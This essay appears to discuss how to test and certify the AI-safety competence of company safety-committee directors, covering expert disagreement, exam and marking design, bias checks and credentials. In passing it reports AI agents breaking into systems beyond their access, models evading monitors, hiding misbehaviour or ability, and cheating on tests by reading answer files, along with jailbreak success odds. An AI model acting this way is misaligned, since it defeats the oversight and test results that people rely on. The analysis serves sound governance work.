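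Wording also affects the answers within a single survey. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

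The same survey asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. These figures are limited because the researchers answered in December 2024, only about 10% of those invited replied, and the authors think people at frontier companies are probably underrepresented. Portfolio reports that respondents also split almost evenly over the pace of AI development, with 34% most optimistic if it were faster than now, 29% if it stayed the same and 34% if it were slower.

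Some of the most worried people work at frontier developers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others on AI systems that do AI research. In that paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems could compress years of progress into months and might then escape human control for good. They call this outcome far from certain, according to Olson (2026) in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

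Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says these numbers express his beliefs and don't come from a precise model. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, so he is also an expert who changed his mind.

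Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*. He has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence and that fears of extinction are greatly exaggerated. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%, others said it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it, according to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. A fair exam has to let a competent director pass whichever of these views they hold.

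### Facts, forecasts and values

The figures of 20% and 0.12% come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030.

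The sceptics and the worried participants barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

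Most of the gap was in their forecasts of what happens afterwards. The median worried participant predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic predicted 2450. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. No fact about today's models settles which starting point is better, and the Institute expected the answer to one of its best questions for 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap.

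The study was about how likely a catastrophe is, but people who agree on the likelihood can still disagree about what to do because they have different values. Suppose two directors accept the sceptics' 0.12%. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive today, the expected loss would be nearly 10 million lives. One director might think that nobody has the right to impose such a risk on the public. The other might think that people who are ill now have a stronger claim to the medicines AI could help to discover.

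An examiner can mark a factual answer right or wrong. When experts dispute a forecast, a candidate should get marks for understanding why the experts differ, whichever forecast the candidate prefers. The examiner should not mark a candidate's values, but the candidate should notice when a manager presents a value judgment, such as "the risk is acceptable", as a technical finding.

### How a syllabus takes sides

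A syllabus can favour one side through its choice of topics, even if every statement in it is true. The seven topics used earlier to audit courses include deceptive behaviour, loss of control and automated AI research, which matter most to people who fear powerful AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports wider concerns among 272 experts assembled by MIT FutureTech. Asked for their top three of 24 risks, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power and 22.1% disinformation. Of these three, the audit list covers only weapons and cyberattacks.

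The list is defensible because it is based on what a safety committee has to decide, which is a better way to choose topics than the popularity of each risk. But a committee also decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and those might include safeguards against mass manipulation. A certifying body should publish its reasons for leaving a topic out so that people who care about that topic can challenge them.

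Terms can also give one side an advantage. An exam question about a "scheming" model presupposes that models have plans, and a candidate who doubts this has to accept the premise to get the mark. A question about "AI hype" puts a candidate who is worried about AI in the same position. Examiners can usually describe the behaviour instead, such as by writing that a model reported finishing a task it had not finished. If they have to use "AGI", they should print the definition beside it.

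Bias toward one side of an expert disagreement is hardest to see in the marking guide, because candidates don't normally read it. Suppose an exam describes an AI model with mixed test results and asks whether the board should halt its release. If the guide gives full marks only for "halt", the question measures caution. A candidate who would release the model with tighter monitoring, and can explain what result would make them withdraw it, may have understood the evidence just as well.

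Sceptics could reasonably object that any exam would mainly pass people who worry about AI. Those people have more reason to study the arguments for fearing it, so they would arrive better prepared even if every question were neutral. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, all 11 worried participants were AI specialists, compared with two of the 11 sceptics. However, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, had recommended those specialists, so the study doesn't show that knowledge causes worry. The sceptics were also able to do the work, and spent a median of 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the worried group.

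Leaving the disputed risks out would favour the experts who doubt them. A director could then pass without ever hearing the case for loss of control, and a board might take the topic's absence from the exam as a sign that no serious expert believes in it. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 10% or more, which is too large a share for the exam to omit their view. The companies would also benefit commercially from directors who don't ask about such risks.

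Both objections are sound, so the exam should include the disputed risks and give no marks for believing in them. Three kinds of question make this possible.

### Questions about established facts

A factual question needs a source that both camps accept. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review that Bengio chaired, is a good candidate because its purpose is to describe what researchers know and where they disagree. A sceptic might object that Bengio also signed the September paper. The simplest remedy is to have reviewers from both camps check each statement and use only those that both accept. The report came out in February 2026, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so examiners would have to add newer facts themselves.

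Surveys of experts can supply facts too, since people who disagree about the risk can agree on what a survey found. Here is a sample question.

> A manager's slide reads: "AI experts put the risk of human extinction at 18%." The source is AI Impacts' 2024 survey, and a summary is attached. Give four things that the slide gets wrong or leaves out. (4 marks)

The marking guide gives one mark for each of these points, up to four:

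- The figure is the average, and the median was 10%.
- The question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power.
- The respondents had published at six leading conferences and journals, and only about a tenth of those invited replied.
- They answered in December 2024.
- The figure summarises personal estimates of something that has never happened.

A candidate gets no marks for arguing that the true risk is higher or lower. Several of these corrections make the slide less alarming, so the exam should also include a slide that is too reassuring, such as "Experts say AGI is 24 years away, so the board has time." A candidate could point out that, assuming AGI comes this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, and that the definition of AGI was so strict that dangerous systems might arrive well before any system met it.

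### Questions that restate an argument

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test". A person passes by writing an opponent's case so well that judges can't tell it from one written by someone who believes it. An exam can use a simpler version in which people who hold a view decide whether a candidate's answer represents them fairly.

> Some researchers believe that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Others doubt it. Explain each side's case in up to 200 words, so that someone who holds the view would be willing to sign it. (5 marks for each side)

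For each side, the marking guide gives one mark for each point in the table and one for showing how the points fit together.

| Why it could happen | Why it might not |
|---|---|
| AI systems already do a growing share of the research at frontier developers | A shortage of computing power could hold progress back, however many AI researchers there are |
| A developer can run many copies at once, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers | Some parts of the research may be hard to automate |
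| Better systems help to build better successors, which speed up the research again | Each improvement may be harder to find than the last |
| Early evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns | Training a new model takes time, so each trip round the loop does too |

The arguments on the left come from Chan and colleagues, who also acknowledge the difficulties on the right. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the point about time more exact by defining the "generation time" as the time to go round the loop once. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never exceeds 12, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into a year. If a generation can never take less than three months, at most four fit into a year. Ord concludes that growth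 can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches infinity at a fixed date. A candidate who writes that doubters expect no acceleration would therefore misrepresent at least some of them.

People who hold each view should mark the half of the answer that presents it, and the final mark should be the lower of the two. If the marks were averaged, a candidate who scored 5 for one side and 1 for the other would get 3, which might be a pass even though the candidate understands only one side of the argument.

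The Forecasting Research Institute's study is good evidence that candidates can answer this kind of question without holding a particular belief, because its participants could summarise arguments that hardly changed their views. But a reader of the Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the point the worried group listed first, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Each side should therefore write its own list of essential points. A well-coached candidate could memorise both lists, so examiners should sometimes ask how each side would interpret a new incident.

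### Questions about changing one's mind

A director who would hold the same opinion whatever the tests showed is not much use on a safety committee. Examiners use the last kind of question to identify such directors, and do not grade the opinion itself.

> Say how worried you are that a frontier AI model will escape human control by 2030, in words or as a probability. Describe one result from the next year that would make you more worried and one that would make you less worried, and explain why. (6 marks)

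The marking guide gives two marks if someone could observe both results within the year, two if the candidate explains why each result is more likely under one view than the other, and two if the changes are consistent with each other. It gives no marks for the level of worry or the size of the change.

Consistency has an exact meaning here. A person's present estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

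estimate now = P(result) × estimate after the result + P(no result) × estimate after no result

Suppose a candidate gives a 10% chance of loss of control, but says this would rise to 30% if testers found a model that could copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. The candidate thinks there is a 20% chance of such a finding. If testers look and don't find it, the estimate should then fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. A candidate who says that finding nothing wouldn't reassure them at all has made a mistake, whichever experts they agree with. Candidates who prefer words to numbers can satisfy the same rule by saying which result would reassure them.

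The rule also applies to METR's warning that a model which misbehaves less than GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A candidate may find both cheating and its absence worrying, but they can't treat every possible result as a reason to worry more, so they need to name one that would reassure them, such as monitors reliably catching deliberate misbehaviour.

Examiners shouldn't expect large changes. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data on automated research may not settle the dispute, because people start with different assumptions about how the research works. The groups in the Institute's study also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The marking guide has to accept either kind of evidence.

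### Checking the questions for bias

Careful writing won't remove every bias, so the certifying body should also look at how each camp answers. After the exam, a third party could ask candidates in confidence how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of power, and divide them at 10%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The division will be rough, since 48% of the surveyed researchers who expected more good than bad from advanced AI still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

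Comparing pass rates alone would prove little, because one camp may know more. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which test publishers use, compares candidates only with others who have equal or similar total scores. Suppose 100 candidates from each camp have the same total score and answer one question as follows.

| Camp | Right | Wrong | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried | 80 | 20 | 80 / 20 = 4.0 |
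| Less worried | 55 | 45 | 55 / 45 = 1.22 |

The odds ratio is 4.0 / 1.22, or about 3.3. If the question were equally hard for both camps it would be close to 1. A real exam has candidates at many score levels, so the method makes a table like this for each level and combines them:

odds ratio = Σ(*a* × *d* / *n*) / Σ(*b* × *c* / *n*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right and wrong answers from the more worried camp, *c* and *d* are the same counts for the less worried camp, *n* is the number of candidates at that level, and Σ means summing over the levels.

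Educational Testing Service, the American publisher of the GRE, converts the ratio to a scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives about −2.8 here. The sign shows which group the question favours. A value counts as large if its magnitude is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and this one meets both conditions. An odds ratio above about 1.9 passes the 1.5 threshold.

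The certifying body should then review the question, because the number doesn't explain the gap. Suppose the question asks why a "scheming" model would do well on safety tests. Less worried candidates might be losing marks because they reject the word, in which case the examiners should rewrite the question and try it again. But suppose it asks what happened when OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors. If less worried candidates do badly because fewer of them have read the results, the examiners should keep the question, since a safety committee needs directors who know the answer. Dropping every flagged question automatically would gradually remove from the exam whatever one camp had neglected to study.

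Reviewers from both camps should read the question before they learn which camp did better on it. They should write down what a candidate must know to answer it, whether a director needs that knowledge, and whether any term or model answer assumes a disputed view. If they find no such assumption and the knowledge is necessary, the question stays and the syllabus should cover the material better.

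The check is much weaker with small numbers. With 20 candidates in each camp and the same percentages, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.8 to 13. That range includes 1, so the gap would count as negligible under the publisher's rule. Frontier developers have too few directors for this check, so the certifying body would first have to test its questions on a few hundred other people, such as researchers, policy staff and forecasters, including enough sceptics.

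Even a large trial can miss a bias that affects every question in the exam. If each question gives the same advantage to candidates worried about AI risk, their total scores rise too, so comparing candidates with equal totals hides the advantage. The certifying body can partly guard against this by matching candidates on a separate set of questions that reviewers from both camps have accepted as neutral, such as questions on the committee's legal powers.

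## Weighing research and evaluation records

An exam takes months to write and test, so a company filling a committee seat will probably look first at candidates' past work. Careers in machine learning research and AI model evaluation seem closest to the job.

### What a research record shows

Machine learning researchers who spend years training models, comparing them and publishing the results learn how those results go wrong. They know to ask whether the test questions were in the training data, and whether a new method beat an old one only because it had more computing power. They also know that a single run can score well by luck. Suppose a team trains the same model 20 times, and the scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best run will typically score nearly 74%, so a team that reports only that run adds almost 4 points to its score without improving the model.

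The skill is probably real, because a training experiment often produces results within days, and quick, clear feedback is one of the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition. Researchers who have trained large models also know practical details that rarely appear in board papers. For example, a training run usually saves many intermediate copies of the model, and a thief could take any of them.

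A list of papers isn't enough to show a candidate's competence, because a paper may have fifty authors, one of whom designed the experiments while another lent some computers. An appointing body should ask the candidate to pick one paper, explain which part was theirs, and name the result in it that they trust least.

Research gives much less practice at judging organisations. A researcher can usually rerun an experiment or look at the data, but a director has to work out whether managers have left something out of a report. Research also rarely tests whether someone will stand by an unpopular decision. A scientist who recommends rejecting a paper usually does so anonymously and loses nothing by it, while a director who votes to halt a release may face an angry chief executive and hundreds of employees whose shares depend on the release for their value.

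Many researchers also don't know the safety literature, and here there are some figures.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in AI or study it at graduate level. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 100 were doctoral students, and roughly 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

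Respondents first rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Finally, each read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three warned about powerful technology. The fourth, a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, was the comparison.

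| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what a wiser humanity would want) | 8% | 77% |
| Logistic regression, a basic statistical method | — | 2% |
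| Empirical risk minimisation, a theory of how models learn from data | — | 43% |
| Markov random fields, a family of probability models | — | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It underlies much of the worry about loss of control. Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well. Among academics, 70% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. A board that chose one of these academics at random would therefore probably get someone who couldn't explain the idea.

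Not knowing a specialised term doesn't make the person a poor choice. More than 40% of respondents had never heard of two of the machine learning terms, or had heard of them but knew no more, so people often don't know specialised terms even in their own field. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and nobody checked their answers. A director can notice that a model has cheated on a test without knowing any of these terms.

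Respondents who were familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk, but the relationship was weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated (111 respondents, 95% confidence interval about −0.40 to −0.05). Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 respondents knew about it, so the 15% is about four people.

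Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish this. People who are already worried may read more about safety, in which case the worry comes first. The mixture of groups could also produce most of the correlation:

correlation from the gap between two groups = *p*(1 − *p*) × (gap in familiarity / its standard deviation) × (gap in agreement / its standard deviation)

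Here *p* is the share of safety researchers, about 0.09. Their agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's, and the standard deviation was 1.19. If they scored 2 points higher on familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.18 even with no connection between familiarity and concern within either group. Recalculating the figure without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains.

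Randomly assigning the reading passages could have provided evidence of cause and effect, but the passages changed opinions too little for Field to draw a conclusion. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a difference between two passages would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations or more to have an 80% chance of being detected, which is a lot to expect from five minutes of reading.

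Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. If so, researchers as a whole knew even less about safety than the results indicate. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that they come from only seven people. The results also date from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and more researchers have presumably come across these ideas since.

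Concern is hard to measure. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. The centre concluded that it mostly wasn't existential risk, but people answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and they can take a risk seriously without naming it first. A fair exam doesn't score candidates on how worried they are, so the certifying body can set these results aside. It does need Field's evidence that a good research record often doesn't come with knowledge of the safety literature.

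### What evaluators do

Evaluators are more likely to know that literature, because they turn its concerns into tests. An evaluator takes a way a model could cause harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen, and breaks it into tasks that can be run and scored. The evaluator then tries to get the model to perform as well as it can, with suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. A model that fails because a tool is broken gets the same score as one that lacks the ability, so the evaluator checks the records of the runs for bugs, refusals and cheating, decides how to score them, and writes down what the results support.

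Evaluating AI models is among the jobs closest to what a safety committee has to interpret, but outsiders can't easily tell who has done it well. Evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may not be free to describe the flaw they found or the release it delayed. They also work in teams, so a published report may not show who made the difficult decisions. Even a clear finding of no dangerous capability could mean either that the model is harmless or that the test was weak. Outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model, so a thin report may reflect those limits.

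An appointing body can recover some of the missing information by asking the candidate:

1. Which decision about the design or scoring was yours, and how would the result have changed without it?
2. Which of your tests turned out to be wrong, and did the mistake make the model look safer or more dangerous?
3. What access and time did you have, and what were you unable to conclude because of that?
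4. Who wanted a different conclusion, and what did you do about it?
5. Which two colleagues can confirm your part in this?

Candidates can answer without disclosing confidential information if they change the model's name and the numbers. A good answer might be, "I argued for excluding the runs in which the model had read the answer file, and its success rate fell from 60% to 35%." The appointing body should then ask each colleague separately who made the scoring decision, before mentioning the candidate's account. If neither remembers the candidate making it, this episode is no longer evidence that the candidate is a competent evaluator, though the candidate may still be one.

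### How the EU defines an expert

The EU has had to decide what counts as AI expertise at least twice. It did so when choosing 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, and in the code of practice for developers of such models, which covers the teams that run evaluations. The panel can formally alert the office to a serious risk, and its members may evaluate models. The Commission announced the members' names on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

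| | Scientific panel | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to qualify | Each member | The evaluation team as a whole |
| Academic route | A PhD in a relevant area | A PhD, or recognised peer-reviewed publications |
| Accepted instead | "Equivalent experience" | Equivalent research or engineering experience; or having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field |
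| Also needed | Professional experience, "proven scientific impact" and independence from AI providers | A combination of technical skill and knowledge of the risk |
| Who decides | The Commission | The developer |

The panel's legal basis, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), requires up-to-date expertise, independence, objectivity and the ability to work diligently, but not a degree. It leaves the details to a public call for candidates. That call, the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), required a PhD or "equivalent experience", which it doesn't define. Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, risk assessment or the protection of model weights, and submit a CV, up to two pages on their motivation, and a declaration of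 interests going back five years.

Experience can replace the PhD, but the call lists scientific impact separately. An evaluator whose best work is confidential might therefore fail, depending on how generously the Commission interprets "impact". The regulation partly solves this by letting candidates submit a statement from a public authority attesting to their expertise. A certifying body for directors could likewise accept a statement from a government institute that has seen the candidate's confidential evaluations.

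The code of practice is more flexible. Where a field is too new for people to have three years' experience in it, the code accepts equivalent experience from studying the field or working in another with directly transferable knowledge. Evaluating frontier models is a very new field, so many careers could qualify, and the developer decides which do. The code is stricter about outside evaluators, who need significant knowledge of the particular risk and experience running evaluations.

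Neither definition requires a test, and both describe specialists. A panel of 60 can cover all eight areas even if each member knows only one, but a safety committee of five can't.

### Expertise in biographies

An easier approach is to read directors' published biographies and count the experts. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, describes one attempt in *GPT-4, Write a Blog Post About Director Skills and AI*. It used GPT-4 to look for three kinds of expertise in the biographies of 24,035 directors of companies in its global index as of March 2024. "Direct" expertise meant a background in AI, such as a job in machine learning. "Transferable" expertise meant a background that helps a person understand AI, such as a mathematics degree. "Ancillary" expertise meant knowledge of AI's risks and consequences, such as experience in data privacy.

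MSCI estimated that 2.4% of the directors had direct expertise, and that one company in five had at least one such director. When experts are this rare, even a low rate of false positives can mean that many of the directors identified as experts are not. If GPT-4 recognised 90% of the real experts and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else, about four in ten of the people it flagged would not be experts.

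Definitions also affect the count. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 2.7% of directors at S&P 500 companies had disclosed expertise in AI, according to Business Chief (2026). That is about 150 seats if boards average 11 members. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* uses another firm's data from June 2026 and reports "multiple sources" of AI expertise on a quarter of S&P 500 boards. If each source is a different director, those boards alone would have at least 250 expert seats, so the two counts can't be based on the same definition.

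In 2019, MIT researchers searched directors' biographies for 275 keywords that they took as signs of digital knowledge. They called a board "digitally savvy" if at least three directors qualified. Of 1,233 American companies with revenue above $1 billion, 295 had such a board. MIT Sloan reported that these companies had 38% higher revenue growth and 34% higher return on assets than the others.

Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* reports that when the team repeated the search in 2024 with the old keywords, the share of savvy boards had risen from 24% to 72%, and the researchers found no statistically significant link with performance. They then wrote a new list of 162 words that included newer kinds of AI and applied it to 28,779 directors at 2,788 companies. With the new list, 26% of boards qualified. Return on equity averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average at companies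 with qualifying boards and 3.8 points below it at the others.

The jump to 72% may be the most useful result for anyone designing a certificate. Some boards probably learned more about technology in those five years, but directors also had an incentive to add fashionable words to their biographies. The researchers restored the link with performance by changing their word list, so the new result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the list in advance.

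Company size could also explain part of the link. Woerner notes that the savvy companies were probably larger, and larger companies tend to have larger boards. If every director has a 15% chance of matching the keywords, a board of 8 has an 11% chance of reaching three matches and a board of 14 has a 35% chance. Successful companies may also find it easier to recruit well-known technologists, in which case the success came first.

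### Profit as a measure of oversight

Even if digitally savvy boards caused higher profits, this wouldn't show that they oversee safety well. The MIT team was not trying to measure safety. Banner's *Assessing the Impact of a Digitally Savvy Board on Company Performance* defines digital savvy as an understanding of how technology will affect whether companies succeed.

The two skills can also conflict. A director who rightly halts a release will probably reduce that year's profit. If the director instead approves a dangerous model and it helps someone attack a hospital, much of the loss falls on people who own no shares. Severe accidents are also rare enough that a short study could easily miss them. The 2024 study used about three years of data. Over that time, a company with weak safeguards would probably look like a safe one, or slightly more profitable because it had spent less.

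MSCI's more recent work is more cautious about technical knowledge. *Enhancing AI Governance* includes a comment from Erin Young of the Institute of Directors that the most effective boards won't necessarily have the most technical knowledge, but will combine expertise with strategic judgment and accountability. Her comment is an opinion, but directors' biographies contain little that could test it.

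### Three invented candidates

A certifying body can get more out of a career by comparing it with the eight competences than by counting keywords. Consider three imaginary candidates for one seat on a safety committee:

- A capabilities researcher has spent ten years making language models more able, and led the training of two large ones.
- An evaluator has spent four years testing models for cyber and biological risks at an outside organisation. Nearly all of the work is confidential, but two colleagues have separately confirmed which decisions were the candidate's.
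- A regulator inspected the safety of nuclear plants for 20 years and once shut down a reactor over its operator's objections.

A score of 2 means the candidate has done closely similar work, and a 1 means they have done related work that might carry over. A 0 means only that the record contains no evidence of the skill, which the candidate may still have.

| Competence | Researcher | Evaluator | Regulator |
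|---|---|---|---|
| Using the committee's powers | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Interpreting an evaluation | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Testing a safety argument | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overseeing internal training and testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judging the security of weights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the company to its framework | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Assessing an incident report | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Choosing and challenging experts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
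| Total | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The regulator gets 2 for using the committee's powers because of the reactor. Another assessor might give 1, because an inspector has legal authority and doesn't have to sit on the operator's board afterwards. The regulator's other high scores depend on habits learned in nuclear power carrying over to AI. Anthropic makes a similar assumption about Vas Narasimhan's experience with medicines. The researcher gets 1 for incident reports because finding out why a training run failed also requires separating what the logs show from what colleagues believe.

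The regulator has the highest total and would add the most to a committee that already has someone who can interpret evaluations. On a committee without such a member, the regulator would be a risky choice, because nothing in their career suggests they would question a slide giving Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours. The evaluator would be the better choice there, despite the lower total.

The researcher comes last, which may seem harsh because no other candidate has built a frontier model. But a record shows what a candidate knows at the start, and the researcher could probably read the main safety papers in a few months, while the regulator might need much longer to learn how models work. The appointing body should go by the scores if it needs somebody by January, but give more weight to how quickly each candidate could learn if it can wait a year before the new director's first important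 vote.

None of the three would score more than 1 for the security of weights. The researcher knows where the copies of a model are but has never had to protect them from a determined thief. Even if the company appointed all three, the committee would still need someone who has protected valuable data for a living.

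## Weighing security certificates and security careers

Many information security professionals hold one of two well-known credentials, the CISSP or the CISM. Each requires an exam and about five years of work experience, so both are harder to earn than the certificates NACD and INSEAD award to directors. An assessor still needs to know how much of a safety committee's work the CISSP and CISM cover.

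### Which questions are security questions

Stealing a model's weights is much like stealing any other large file. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. If the company limits traffic out of those machines to ten megabits per second, the copying takes more than nine days, which gives the people watching the network a reasonable chance of noticing. Security professionals routinely think of such limits, but a machine learning researcher, who mostly wants files to move faster, might not.

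An employee, or someone using an employee's password, could steal a model's weights. Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing them or letting someone else steal them. If 200 people have access and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 18% a year. With 20 people, it is about 2%. Directors can't know the true figure for each person, but they can ask how many people have access and why.

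An AI agent that reaches systems it shouldn't, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, is partly a security problem. Security staff follow a rule called least privilege, which gives each account only the access its task needs. The rule limits the damage whether the agent is acting against its operator, making a mistake or trying to get a better test score.

Security work also teaches people to assume an adversary who looks for the weakest point and tries again after failing. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten wordings, each with the same independent chance of success, would get at least one past the model about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a director with a security background is likely to ask about repeated attempts as well as single ones.

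Other parts of the job have little to do with security. A hospital's model can get a dose wrong without any attacker being involved. When a model scores low on a test of dangerous ability, a security specialist may rightly suspect that it is hiding its ability, but an evaluator is needed to rule out a broken tool or poor instructions. Security experience also doesn't teach what a committee may legally require.

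Security habits can even be a disadvantage. Security staff try to give as few people as possible access to anything valuable, while outside evaluators do better work with more access to the model. A committee has to weigh the security risk of giving access against the benefit to the evaluation, and a director who has only worked in security may find that harder than expected.

### How the CISSP and the CISM work

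ISC2, a membership body for security professionals, awards the CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional). ISACA awards the CISM (Certified Information Security Manager), which more than 107,000 people have obtained since 2002. ISC2's *CISSP Certification Exam Outline* and ISACA's *How to get CISM certified* give the main rules for these certificates. *Mastering CISM Domains*, from the training company Destination Certification, gives the length and pass mark of the CISM exam.

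| | CISSP | CISM |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | 100–150 questions in three hours | 150 multiple-choice questions in four hours |
| Pass mark | 700 out of 1,000 | 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 |
| Experience | Five years, in at least two of eight domains | Five years in security management, in at least three of four domains, within the ten years before applying |
| Who confirms it | An ISC2-certified professional, or ISC2 itself | A supervisor or manager |
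| Renewal | 120 education credits every three years | 120 hours of education every three years, with at least 20 each year |

A degree in computing or another approved credential can replace one of the five years of work experience the CISSP requires, but holding more than one doesn't replace a second year. ISC2 revised the list of approved credentials on 1 April 2026, and the CISM is on it, according to ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026). Someone who passes the exam without the required experience can become an Associate of ISC2 and has six years to gain it. A candidate whose CV mentions only a pass in the CISSP exam may never have worked in security.

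According to ISC2's *Apply for Certification*, the endorser attests that the candidate is in good standing in the industry and that, to the best of the endorser's knowledge, the candidate's account of their experience is true. The endorser doesn't have to judge how well the candidate did the work, so the endorsement is weaker than it sounds. Candidates who know no certified professional can ask ISC2 to endorse them if they provide proof of employment. ISC2 audits a random share of applications.

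CISSP holders can renew without resitting the exam. According to ANSI's *Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) Certification*, they can earn the required credits from webinars, courses and events. ISC2 then renews the certificate automatically if they have paid the annual fee, which ISC2 (2024) set at $135. Someone who passed in 2012 could have kept the certificate ever since without being tested on AI agents.

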